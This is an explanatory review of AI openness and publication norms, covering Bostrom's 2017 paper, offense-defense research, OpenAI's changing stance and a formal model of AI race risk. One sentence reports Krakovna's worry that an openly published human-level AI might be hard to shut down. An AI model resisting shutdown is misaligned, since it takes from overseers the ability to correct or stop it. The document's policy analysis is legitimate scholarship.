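# Openness, publication norms and the offense-defense balance of AI research

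## What can an AI developer publish, and why would it hold anything back?

Openness in AI research is the degree to which a developer shares its science, code, data, model weights, safety methods, capabilities, plans or goals with outsiders. Publication norms are researchers' shared expectations about what to publish, when, and to whom. In most sciences, researchers are expected to publish promptly and in full, and AI researchers long did the same. Since about 2015, they have argued over whether to continue. A paper that lets a university group repeat an experiment may also help a fraudster, a rival company trying to catch up, or people building defenses.

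Two papers from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a University of Oxford group that studied large risks to humanity, discuss the question at length. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, FHI's founder, the philosopher Bostrom (2016), asked what greater openness would do in the long run, up to and including the arrival of AI more capable than people. He knew of no earlier academic work directly on the subject. The paper was first released as a technical report, then published in the journal *Global Policy* in 2017. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked a narrower question, whether publishing research that could be misused helps attackers more than defenders.

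### What a developer can share

A modern AI model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model does its task well, which takes data, computing power and money. So a developer has several different things it could give away, and it can be generous with one and secretive about another. Disclosure means any sharing of knowledge beyond the group that produced it, from a private warning to full publication. The main things a developer can disclose are these:

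- An idea, even one that a researcher mentions in conversation, lets a recipient skip much of the search for an approach that works.
- A paper lets other researchers check a result and try to reproduce it.
- Source code lets a recipient run or modify the method without having to reconstruct it from a description.
- Training data lets a recipient train a different model, or look for errors and biases in the data behind an existing one.
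- Model weights let a recipient run and alter the finished model without paying to train it and without the developer's continuing consent.
- Access through an interface, such as a chat website, lets a recipient use the model on terms that the developer sets and can withdraw.
- Capability results, such as test scores, let outsiders judge what a system can do and prepare for it, without telling them how to build one.
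- Safety methods let other developers make their own systems safer.
- Plans and goals let governments, rivals and the public see where a developer is heading, and adapt or object.

A neural network's results can be hard to reproduce from the paper alone, because the settings take a lot of tuning and computing setups differ. Krakovna (2016) made this point in *Clopen AI*, an essay for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. She thought papers and data were more essential to research than code and less dangerous to share. She also separated technical information (papers, data, code) from strategic information (goals, forecasts, who sits on the ethics board). She suggested that developers could split even the code. They might publish the part that defines a system's objective, so that the public could check it against society's values, and keep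 back the part that makes the system good at achieving it.

What a developer releases also affects who benefits. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, a strong scientific insight is most useful to highly capable groups that could not quite have reached it themselves. Code is more useful to less skilled groups, since experts could rebuild it from the paper. Weights are most useful to people who cannot afford the training. A developer that publishes the paper but withholds the weights therefore mostly holds back people with little money and does much less to stop a wealthy state.

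No real laboratory is completely open or completely secret. Bostrom imagined a maximally open lab, with webcams and microphones running all day so that outsiders could listen in on research conversations and management meetings. Even a secretive lab leaks ideas when staff and interns move elsewhere.

### Why AI researchers published openly

Around 2015 and 2016, most leading developers were very open by the standards of private industry. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it on preprint servers, which are websites for papers that a journal has not yet reviewed. Sometimes they also released the code. All four companies gave away software platforms for building machine learning systems. Bostrom noted that many other firms, especially those working on applications, were more secretive.

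AI developers publish partly because of the culture of science. In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described a "communist norm" under which scientists hand their findings to the community and keep only a claim to recognition and esteem. Later studies found very wide support for this norm among scientists.

A company has shareholders, though, and needs its own reason to give research away. The main one seems to have been hiring. Researchers build their reputations by publishing, and Bostrom thinks this motive is probably strongest among the most capable young people, who have the most to gain from showing what they can do. A firm that wants to hire them has to let them publish. *Here's Why Elon Musk and Everyone Else Is Betting Big on AI* (Higginbotham, 2015) reported that Apple was having trouble recruiting AI experts, partly because it did not want to share results. Facebook contributed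 code partly to keep its engineers happy. Google also published, but tended to wait until it had gained a significant strategic advantage from a finding.

Companies had other commercial reasons to publish. Doing original research keeps a company able to understand other people's research. Copying takes time, so the originator of an idea has a head start even after publishing it. A company can also give software away and earn money from related services. None of these reasons involves a judgment that publication was safe. Openness suited researchers' careers and companies' recruitment, and it would probably weaken if those interests changed.

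OpenAI, which launched as a nonprofit on December 11, 2015, with funding commitments of $1 billion, emphasized openness more than any other organization. In its launch post, OpenAI (2015) wrote that its staff would be "strongly encouraged" to make their research public in papers, blog posts or code, and that it would let everyone use any patents it obtained. Its co-chair Elon Musk favored openness because he thought the best defense against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible, so that no small group could hold the power alone. The analyst Ben Thompson, whom Higginbotham cited, thought the launch post might be a recruiting advertisement.

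OpenAI's leaders privately expected the openness to be temporary. On January 2, 2016, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the rival laboratory DeepMind, wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might be "actually very dangerous." He linked to a blog post, "Should AI Be Open?", that made the case. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, responded to the post in an email to his colleagues the same day, writing that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science." He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes." Musk answered "Yup." The newsletter Internal Tech Emails (2026) reprinted the exchange from the court record of Musk's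 lawsuit against OpenAI. When OpenAI (2024) quoted Sutskever's email in its own defense, it left out the remark about recruitment.

OpenAI's public statements also moved toward publishing less, though in milder terms. On an early mission page, OpenAI promised not to keep information private for private benefit, but said it expected in the long term to create formal processes for "keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns." In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it still published most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this. So when it withheld the largest versions of its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019, it was doing something it had said it would do. The founding promise was also looser than people tend to remember, because it "strongly encouraged" researchers to publish but did not commit OpenAI to publishing everything.

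### Misuse and racing

Companies have always had a selfish reason for secrecy, since a firm may not recover its research costs if competitors can use its ideas for free. The Oxford papers discuss reasons that would apply even to a developer with no interest in profit.

One reason to hold research back is that someone might use it to cause harm. Shevlane and Dafoe gave the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive over the phone. They also listed fake product reviews and news articles, facial recognition that targets vulnerable groups, and drones that disrupt air traffic. The Future of Humanity Institute and two partner centers had already brought together more than 30 experts in early 2017 for a workshop on "bad actors" and AI, which led to a widely read report on malicious uses the following year.

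Research that could be misused may also help defenders, so the possibility of misuse does not settle whether to publish it. In international relations, the offense-defense balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending, and scholars have applied the concept to weapons such as the machine gun. Shevlane and Dafoe applied it to knowledge, asking whether publishing a given piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more.

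The other reason to hold research back is that sharing it can intensify a race between developers. If every developer has the same algorithms, nobody is far ahead. A leading developer that stops to test its system, or accepts a slower but safer design, may then lose its lead to a less careful competitor. This was Bostrom's main worry about sharing code and science in the long run, although he thought openness was probably beneficial in the near term. Developers can end up in such a race even if none of them wants to hurt anyone, because each fears that the others will not wait.

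These two worries both fall under the word "safety," but they can call for opposite policies. Sharing training methods only with a few reputable competitors keeps the methods from criminals, but it does nothing to slow a race and may well speed one up. If a lab instead keeps its methods secret and sells access to the finished model, its competitors learn little about how to build one, but a fraudster gets a working tool, subject to whatever controls the lab applies.

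Carelessness can also cause harm, though Shevlane and Dafoe mostly set it aside. They mention a graduate student who released a computer worm meant to be harmless and found it far more virulent than expected.

### Information hazards and responsible disclosure

One of two older ideas the debate borrowed was the "information hazard," a risk that arises from spreading true information. Bostrom had introduced the term in a 2011 paper, "Information Hazards: A Typology of Potential Harms from Knowledge." Accurate instructions for making a dangerous virus, for example, are hazardous because they work, so correcting the record, the usual remedy for a falsehood, doesn't help. Such information may still be worth publishing, since the same facts may help vaccine developers more than they help attackers. By 2016 Krakovna could use the phrase without explanation when she described people's fears about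 open-sourcing artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities).

Responsible disclosure comes from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program first tells the maker privately. The maker sends users a patch, and after a delay the researcher tells the public. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two students who built a copy of GPT-2, told Shevlane and Dafoe that the delay is often only about a month. The private warning gives the maker a head start over attackers, and the later publication lets everyone else learn from the flaw. The practice depends on there being someone to warn who can fix the problem. OpenAI borrowed the term in 2019, when it called its handling of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure."

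### The two Oxford groups

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, initially for three years, with money from the technology author James Martin through what is now the Oxford Martin School. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of the institute's longest-serving researchers, reports that the School provided £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and another £1.2 million up to 2014. The institute first studied human enhancement and global catastrophes, and AI became a main subject from about 2011.

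FHI received larger sums after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014. According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), FHI and a sister center at Cambridge would share £1 million from the Future of Life Institute, using money from Musk and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Musk helped to start OpenAI the same year. Open Philanthropy then became FHI's most important funder, with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. It intended part of this money for FHI's work on AI governance, the rules and institutions that steer how people develop and use AI. Shevlane and Dafoe also thanked Open Philanthropy for funding their paper. Most of the money for this work came from people who already considered advanced AI a serious danger.

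Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, joined FHI in 2017 to set up its Governance of AI Program. The program became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018 and grew into FHI's largest team. It left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent nonprofit. Sandberg attributes the move to the Faculty of Philosophy's restrictions. Dafoe was also leaving for a senior post at DeepMind, which Oxford would not let him combine with his university post. Ben Garfinkel now leads GovAI, which concentrates on possible security threats from general-purpose AI.

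The Future of Humanity Institute closed on April 16, 2024. The faculty had frozen its fundraising and hiring in 2020, which left much of the 2018 grant unspent, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

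## What did Bostrom's 2017 paper conclude about openness?

Bostrom concluded that more openness about AI research was probably good for the world in the near term, but that sharing science and code could become dangerous as developers got close to AI more capable than people. He welcomed openness about safety methods and goals at any stage. He used "openness" without qualification to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas, so most of his general arguments concern technical research. He called his conclusions tentative.

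### Does openness speed up AI?

For the near term, Bostrom asked whether openness makes AI develop and spread faster, and then whether faster AI is desirable.

Bostrom concluded that if developers opened up the research they already had, more people would benefit at almost no extra cost, because software and algorithms are non-rival goods, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. AI would spread only slightly faster, because so much research was already public.

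In the long run, openness can also change how much firms invest in research. Economists in the tradition of Joseph Schumpeter describe a trade-off between static efficiency (making the best use of existing inventions) and dynamic efficiency (producing new ones). A firm with a monopoly on an idea charges more for it, which excludes some users, but the profit also rewards the firm for funding the research. A rule that discouraged patents and trade secrets could therefore slow AI progress.

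Some rewards would remain under such a rule. Firms would still gain "absorptive capacity," the ability to follow other people's research, and attract researchers who publish to signal their skill. A firm may also own a complementary asset, one that the new idea makes more valuable. Bostrom's example is a mining company that invents a way to reach ore deposits it already owns. It profits even if others copy the technique. The first firm to know that a technology works can also trade on that knowledge before markets react.

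Openness also saves money, because firms don't have to negotiate over other people's patents and labs don't duplicate each other's secret work. Since openness can both speed up and slow down progress, Bostrom thought it might be impossible to say in general which effect a rule requiring it would have on AI. A slight slowdown might be worth accepting because more people would have cheap access to existing technology, but the harm from a large one would probably outweigh that benefit.

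Bostrom thought that one lab's voluntary decision to open up was more likely to speed AI up than a rule imposed on all labs. A general rule cuts the profits that every developer can expect from new ideas, whereas one lab's choice leaves other firms' patents and secrets alone, so they keep most of their usual reasons to invest. He assumed that the lab would otherwise have spent the lost income on something with no effect on technology. Even then the result is uncertain, because in a 2003 growth model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul, philanthropic research can drive out so much commercial research that growth falls. Bostrom's best guess was that open research would still speed progress, at least where it dealt with theory or better methods and did not compete directly with a commercial product.

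### Is faster AI desirable?

Bostrom expected faster AI development to do more good than harm in the near and medium term, mainly through economic growth. Self-driving vehicles might prevent many of the 1.2 million road deaths a year, and the consultancy McKinsey had forecast an economic impact of several trillion dollars a year by 2025. He treated AI's effects on jobs and inequality as a continuation of automation since the Industrial Revolution. That automation had caused heavy disruption during the transition and then brought very large gains.

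He also listed harms, including autonomous weapons, cyberattacks, surveillance of dissidents and dependence on complex systems that could fail. He thought benefits were at least as plausible in each of these areas. Automated weapons might kill fewer civilians, for example, and better surveillance might suppress crime. He would have made an exception to openness for something as specific as the code for autonomous weapons. But basic research in machine learning serves so many purposes that a lab usually can't speed up only the good ones.

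This part of the argument is mostly extrapolation. Bostrom noted that the McKinsey forecast covered several technologies besides AI, and he did not estimate how much openness would add to the gains. His optimism also depends on AI behaving like earlier technologies, an assumption he dropped when he discussed the long term.

### Three long-term effects

Bostrom judged the long-term effects of openness by how it would affect two problems. The control problem is how to build advanced AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that the people or institutions that such AI empowers use it for the common good. Openness could affect both problems by speeding up AI development, making the race to build advanced AI closer, and drawing in more outsiders.

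Faster progress leaves less time to solve the control problem. Safety research was likely to be fairly open anyway, so a general increase in openness would help other AI research more. Safety research may also be harder to divide among scattered researchers. But advanced AI might protect humanity from engineered pandemics or nuclear war, so its earlier arrival could shorten our exposure to those risks. The effect on the political problem depends on the state of world politics when advanced AI arrives, which Bostrom thought hard to predict. He gave speed little weight overall because he did not expect slightly more openness to change the arrival date much.

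Bostrom gave much more weight to competition. A closer race makes the control problem harder because the leading developer has less time to make its system safe. It also affects the political problem in several ways, some of them attractive.

### Monopoly and computing power

Openness makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Musk made this argument for OpenAI, and Bostrom agreed that this is a real advantage. Who gains from openness depends on what is scarce. If everyone has the algorithms, whoever can buy the most computing power has an advantage, which favors governments and others who are already rich. If computing power is plentiful and only one idea is missing, openness can help a small group, which can use everyone else's published ideas and only has to find the missing one itself.

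Bostrom illustrated this with a model that he called too simple to be realistic. Suppose building advanced AI takes k key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r per year. After y years, a lone researcher has found a given idea with probability p = 1 − e^(−ry), and all k ideas with probability p^k. A group of n researchers has found a given idea with probability q = 1 − e^(−rny), and all k ideas with probability q^k. The group is therefore (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed.

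If ry is 0.1, a group of ten is about 6.6 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher when one idea is missing, and about 290 times as likely when three are missing. Under complete secrecy, every group has to find all the ideas itself, so large groups have an enormous advantage. If everyone publishes, only the last idea is left to find, and a group's chances rise roughly in proportion to its size.

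Chatham House, a London policy institute, made the risk of monopoly its main argument for open AI in a 2024 essay. The essay credits Bostrom with noting the risk and says the case for closed development leaves it out. Bostrom considered the risk but still judged that a closer race would, on balance, make the political problem worse for anyone whose priority was to avoid existential catastrophe (the extinction of humanity or the permanent ruin of its prospects).

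It is also doubtful that open code takes much power away from large companies. Chatham House acknowledged that creating a new model is prohibitively expensive, and that customers of AI services indirectly pay a small set of cloud companies for computing power. *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* argues that claims about open AI often overlook how concentrated the industry is. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) adds that companies can use selective openness to strengthen their own technical standards and ecosystems without giving up much power. Similarly to the mining example, a company that rents out computers may gain by giving away software that requires them.

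Bostrom described computing power as fairly widespread, including internationally. That now looks wrong for the largest models. If only a few organizations can afford to train them, publishing the code creates fewer serious competitors than he feared and spreads control less widely than supporters of openness hope.

### A single world authority

Openness also makes a "singleton" less likely. Bostrom uses this word for a world order with one decision-making body at the highest level that can solve global coordination problems. A singleton could be a dictatorship, but many people could also share control of it, so someone can consistently oppose a takeover by a small group and still want a singleton.

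Bostrom had two reasons for wanting a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. First, at some level of technology, attacking may become much cheaper than defending. If engineering a destructive microbe became cheap while protection stayed expensive, then in a world of many independent powers somebody would eventually release one, by accident, in a war or as part of a blackmail attempt. Second, he worried about digital minds, meaning AI workers whose welfare might matter. Their owners would have an incentive to keep copying them until another copy, working as hard as possible, earned only enough to cover its electricity and hardware. A country that protected digital minds would lose business to countries that did not.

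*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that in every final scenario it considers, competition between several AIs is better for humanity than the dominance of one. This doesn't fully rebut Bostrom, since a singleton need not be a single AI. He also doubted that competing AIs would keep each other in check for humanity's benefit, just as competition among humans did little for other hominid species. AIs that different labs built from the same public code might also share the same flaw, so openness could increase the number of AIs without making them more varied.

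Bostrom did describe a version of a divided world that might work. AIs with different goals would compete for human customers, much as companies do, under a state strong enough to enforce the law on them. He compared humans without such a state to the small principalities of 17th-century Europe, which had to seek protection from stronger powers. These analogies can't show how likely either outcome is. Bostrom also writes much more about the dangers of a divided world than about the danger that a single authority might be oppressive and impossible to remove.

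### Outside safety work and public foresight

Secrecy stops outside experts from making an AI system safer or more capable, but Bostrom suggested that safety work might gain more from letting them in. Developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because capability is tested more often and more objectively, and outsiders can correct a group that is too optimistic. Outsiders may also care more about the public good, because they have less to gain from a more powerful product.

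The argument can reverse for an unusually careful developer, whose project might attract less careful contributors. Bostrom warned that most groups will think they are unusually careful whether or not they are. Outsiders may also prefer to work on capability because it is more fun or looks better to employers. He cited no measurements of where outside contributors put their effort.

Bostrom wanted outsiders to help with safety where developers could arrange it without revealing too much sensitive information. This may be difficult to arrange. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a 2024 meeting on open AI, notes that safety evaluation can benefit from access to logits, the raw scores that a language model gives to possible next words. A description of a developer's plans does not provide that access. However, a developer could give selected testers the logits without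 publishing its code or weights.

Openness about capabilities also helps governments and the public plan, by showing them what AI can do and what is coming. A government could also see when to take over a leading project. Publishing code, however, makes a takeover harder because it spreads development across many groups and countries. Bostrom was unsure whether government control would be good, since that depends on who would otherwise be in charge, but he thought it was probably beneficial for more people to be able to anticipate advances in AI.

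*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that a race is also likely to promote secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. The foresight that Bostrom hoped for may therefore be hardest to get during a race, when people most need it.

### Present people and future generations

How much weight to give these effects depends partly on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year. If AI could greatly extend and improve life, a delay of even a few years would mean that many people alive today die before they can benefit. Someone who gives priority to existing people therefore has a strong reason to want AI soon, and to favor openness if it speeds AI up.

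Such a person might also welcome a closer race, because it makes the benefits more likely to be widely shared. The resources of an advanced civilization could be so large that getting a small share would matter far more to an individual than increasing a small share to a large one.

If future generations count equally, a few years' delay matters very little compared with the loss of everyone who might ever live. The priority is then to lower the total risk of existential catastrophe. Sharing code and science could raise that risk by taking away a leading developer's chance to slow down, so Bostrom's long-term verdict on sharing them was negative.

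Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, later considered the case where only existing people count. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. Compared with never launching, launching now raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that launching kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97%.

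If safety improves over time, especially once researchers have the finished system to study, then under many of Bostrom's assumptions the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause before full deployment, often for months or a few years. A close race prevents developers from pausing. The 2026 results therefore give even people who care only about the living a reason to worry about sharing code at the last stage. On this point, the two moral views are closer than the 2017 paper suggested.

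In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom described the 2026 paper as an argument for accelerationism, which he called "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A partial reply is that Bostrom restricted his analysis to existing people and left the view that includes future generations for later work. The 97% figure also applies to a choice between launching immediately and never launching, so it does not mean that a 97% risk is acceptable when waiting could reduce it.

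### Verdicts by form of openness

A developer can share some things without sharing others, so Bostrom judged them separately.

| What a developer shares | Near term | Long term | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Good | Risky, especially close to advanced AI | Spreads useful technology now, but could later tighten the race |
| Data | Good | Similar to science and code | Often useful for only one application, and may raise privacy problems |
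| Safety methods and risk analysis | Good | Good, if sharing them reveals little else | Helps every developer control its systems |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Good | Mixed | Helps society prepare, but may intensify the race |
| Goals, values and governance | Good | Generally good | Builds trust and favors projects with widely shared goals |

Bostrom was most confident about safety methods, where he called openness "unambiguously good" as long as it did not spill over too much into other kinds of openness. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* raises the objection that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because selfish developers who value their own survival may accept larger risks than would be good for humanity. For example, a developer might refuse to launch a system with a 60% chance of disaster but launch it once a published technique has cut the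 chance to 20%. The technique would then have increased the risk to the world, since the developer would not have launched without it. The objection is weaker for a developer that would have launched anyway, because a better safety technique then makes disaster less likely.

Openness about safety can also be hard to separate from openness about capabilities. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls for "extreme transparency" in research on making AI do what people want. Researchers would register their plans in advance and release their datasets, evaluation tools and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from the start, so that others could find errors early. This fits Bostrom's advice when the model is small and experimental, but a public checkpoint of a highly capable model would give away the model along with the safety research.

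In her August 2016 response to the technical report, Krakovna thought it would be extremely unsafe to publish all the code for a human-level general AI before extensive testing, since anyone with enough computing power could run it and it might be difficult to shut down. She wanted the leading companies to agree on guidelines for what to share, but admitted that outsiders would find it hard to check whether companies followed them.

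### Starting open and closing later

The conclusion about open science and code also depends on how far off advanced AI is. If it is still far off, whatever a lab could publish today will probably have spread widely by the last stage of the race even if the lab keeps it secret. Early openness would then do little to narrow the gap between the final competitors. A lab could publish now, gain the near-term benefits and stop when the race became dangerous.

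Bostrom raised the main objection to this himself. One of the best reasons for openness is that it might prevent a monopoly. But a lab that can stop being open whenever it likes may do so just when it has something worth monopolizing, so its rivals can't count on a share of the benefits.

A binding promise of openness would help more, because rivals who knew they would benefit even if they lost would have less reason to put speed ahead of safety. But a lab that bound itself to publish its code would also make the race closer. Bostrom left this conflict unresolved, and said only that people who oppose openness at the late stages may still favor it early on, when its drawbacks are smaller. He added that a lab might find it easier to go from closed to open than from open to closed, which would be a reason to start closed.

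Sutskever had proposed much the same sequence to his OpenAI colleagues in January 2016, with openness first and closing later. That was four months before O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016) linked to the technical report.

In his bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, *What We Can Do Now About Superintelligence*, Reddel (2020) doubted that AI researchers could easily reverse course. He modeled openness as a process in which earlier choices shape later ones, with a bias toward more openness. The process gets stuck only at the most open position. He therefore recommended as little openness as possible about science, code, data and development tools, and as much as possible about safety techniques, goals and the makeup of ethics boards. AI companies have since cut back what they publish, which counts against the idea that openness locks itself in. The cutbacks fit Bostrom's objection better,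 since they show how little outsiders can rely on a voluntary policy. However, companies cannot take back what they have already published.

Developers could also share the benefits of AI without sharing the technology. In 2017 Bostrom suggested that they might own stock in one another, set up joint research ventures or pledge to collaborate. He developed the stock idea in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). One or more companies would build the AI, and people and governments around the world, including rival powers, could buy shares. Shareholders would receive profits and votes without needing to see any code.

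In theory, wider ownership avoids the conflict between openness and safety, because a rival can gain from the leader's success without catching up. The promise of a share in the gains would rest on property law, which is harder to change than one company's publication policy. But a government could still seize the company or block sales abroad, and people without savings would have little direct say. Bostrom acknowledged that current opportunities to invest were certainly not enough to make America's rivals give up their own projects, but he thought wider ownership might make those projects less urgent or smaller.

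### How much of this rests on evidence?

The economic part of the paper draws on extensive research on innovation, most of it from outside AI. The work on skill signaling, for instance, dealt with open-source programmers, and Bostrom extended it to AI researchers. He described the economic literature as inconclusive. The long-term part draws on much less data, because nobody had observed a race to build superhuman AI. It relies on simple models, analogies and judgments about which effects are larger.

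One crucial assumption is that a lead at the end of the race would matter a great deal. Scott Alexander had described two possibilities in *Should AI Be Open?*, the blog post that Hassabis sent to Musk. If AI passes human ability slowly, the world will probably have many systems of similar strength, and people can adjust them until they work well. OpenAI's approach makes sense in that case, because the main worry is who controls the systems. If AI jumps ahead suddenly, people may not get a chance to correct a system they did not prepare for. Bostrom did not estimate how likely either case was, so readers who disagree about the speed of progress can accept his reasoning and still reach different conclusions about openness.

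The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made another argument for openness in *Transparent AGI*, a March 2016 blog post. He wrote that openness affects what kind of system gets built, while people who fear open AI tend to imagine one fixed system and ask who should have it. He expected a large and varied community without commercial goals to build a more robust and beneficial AI than a closed group would. Openness would make it easier for malicious people to get the system, but closed development would raise the chance of an accident at a company or government agency with narrow aims, which he thought could be the greater danger. He also expected secrets to leak from companies if AI took years of gradual improvement.

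Bostrom had considered whether open collaboration might change the design of AI, but thought the effects too uncertain to count. Open projects might produce more modular systems, or they might keep making small improvements and miss a better overall design. Goertzel's evidence was mainly the quality of large open-source projects such as Linux. Their quality does not show that an open community would solve the control problem, because software can run reliably and still pursue the wrong goal. Goertzel's point about leaks is stronger, although a developer whose secret leaks after a year may still have had enough time for safety work.

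Some readers used the paper to support stronger claims than it makes. The post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* cites it while arguing that by sharing its results, OpenAI was making it easier to create less safety-conscious competitors to DeepMind. Bostrom shared the long-term worry but thought openness at the time was probably beneficial.

Bostrom says little about misuse. He mentions weapons, cyberattacks and surveillance in his discussion of the near term, and says that policymakers should monitor them. He gives no method for deciding whether a particular publication would help attackers more than defenders, and he discusses attack and defense only to argue for global coordination. He also says nothing specific about releasing a trained model's weights or letting the public use a model through an interface. The paper would therefore be little help to a lab deciding whether to release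 a finished model that could write convincing fake news.

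## Does openness make a race to advanced AI more dangerous?

Openness can make a race more dangerous if it brings several developers to the last stage at about the same time. Bostrom's main objection to sharing science and code was that it would leave the leading developer no time to spare for safety.

### How sharing could use up the time for safety

One developer may lead another because it has better algorithms, more computing power or better data. If everyone has the same algorithms, or even the same source code, any lead comes mainly from computing power and data. Bostrom therefore expected openness to put more developers near the front.

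The leading developer may need extra time for safety work, because it might be impossible to design, install or test part of the safety mechanism until the rest of the system works. Bostrom imagined a case where this takes six more months. A developer with a year's lead can do the work and still finish first, but a rival only two months behind can overtake it long before the work is done. With enough rivals, Bostrom expected at least one to go ahead without adequate safeguards. A large group of competitors would also find it harder to agree that everyone should wait.

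A safe system may also perform worse. In Bostrom's example, a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a comfortable lead could accept this for a while and use the time to find a better safety method, or to arrange global coordination that permanently prevents the launch of less safe systems. In a close race, a developer that accepted the slower system could lose its lead.

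The argument assumes that some important safety work can't be done early. If developers could finish it beforehand on smaller models, a close race would be much less dangerous. The argument also depends on whether the leader would use a longer lead for safety. Secrecy can let a developer wait, but a company might prefer to use a two-year lead to build a more powerful system.

### What publication does for small groups

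Bostrom's simple model of missing ideas also gives a rough sense of how publication adds competitors. Suppose that r = 0.01 per year and that everyone works for y = 5 years. The chances of success are then:

| | One idea missing | Three ideas missing |
|---|---|---|
| Lone researcher succeeds | 4.9% | 0.012% |
| Group of ten succeeds | 39% | 6.1% |
| Group's advantage | About 8 times | About 525 times |

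If other people publish two of the three ideas, the group's advantage over the lone researcher falls from a factor of about 525 to about 8, because the lone researcher's chance rises about 420-fold and the group's only about 6.5-fold.

A lone researcher is still unlikely to succeed. But if a hundred work separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1.2% with three ideas missing and over 99% with one missing. A leading developer that wants to wait has to worry that any of them, including the least careful, might succeed.

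However, the model counts only ideas. A hundred lone researchers with every idea in hand still can't compete if they can't afford the training.

Recent evidence suggests that ideas can make up for a good deal of computing power, at least for well-funded followers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. Less than six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, which it had trained with about an eleventh as many operations. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on Epoch's index of general capability, and Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2. Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and the comparison doesn't show how much Moonshot learned from published research. Still, training Kimi K2.5 took far more computing power than a lone researcher could pay for. Openness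 therefore seems more likely to add a few companies to the race than many individuals.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

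For example, a team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.9 scores 0.3. It loses to a weaker team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.6, and the world then faces an 80% chance of disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster. When μ is large, differences in capability matter more than anything a team could gain by cutting corners on safety.

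The model assumes that the teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. The result depends on what the teams know.

In the **no-information** case, the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s − s(1 − e) = se. But the team also adds a risk of disaster of ε to the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

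With private information, each team knows only its own capability, x, and chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1, so weaker teams take bigger risks. The overall risk is 1 − μn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if μ is less than en − e + 1. Otherwise it is (en − e + 1)^n/((n + 1)μ^n).

When information is public, every team knows every team's capability. The leader only has to worry about the runner-up, which is behind by some amount Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up has to lower its own to s − Δ to catch up, which is then its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up. The two options are equally good when s = Δ/e, so the leader chooses that safety level, or 1 if its lead is large enough. With e = 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ is less than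 e. Otherwise it is higher by (μ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)μ^n).

These formulas give the following risks of disaster for some sample values:

| Situation | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
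| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The model has no variable for openness about algorithms, but openness could change several of the variables it does have. It would probably add teams, and it would bring their capabilities closer together, which roughly corresponds to a smaller μ. In the table, either change to the first row makes disaster more likely.

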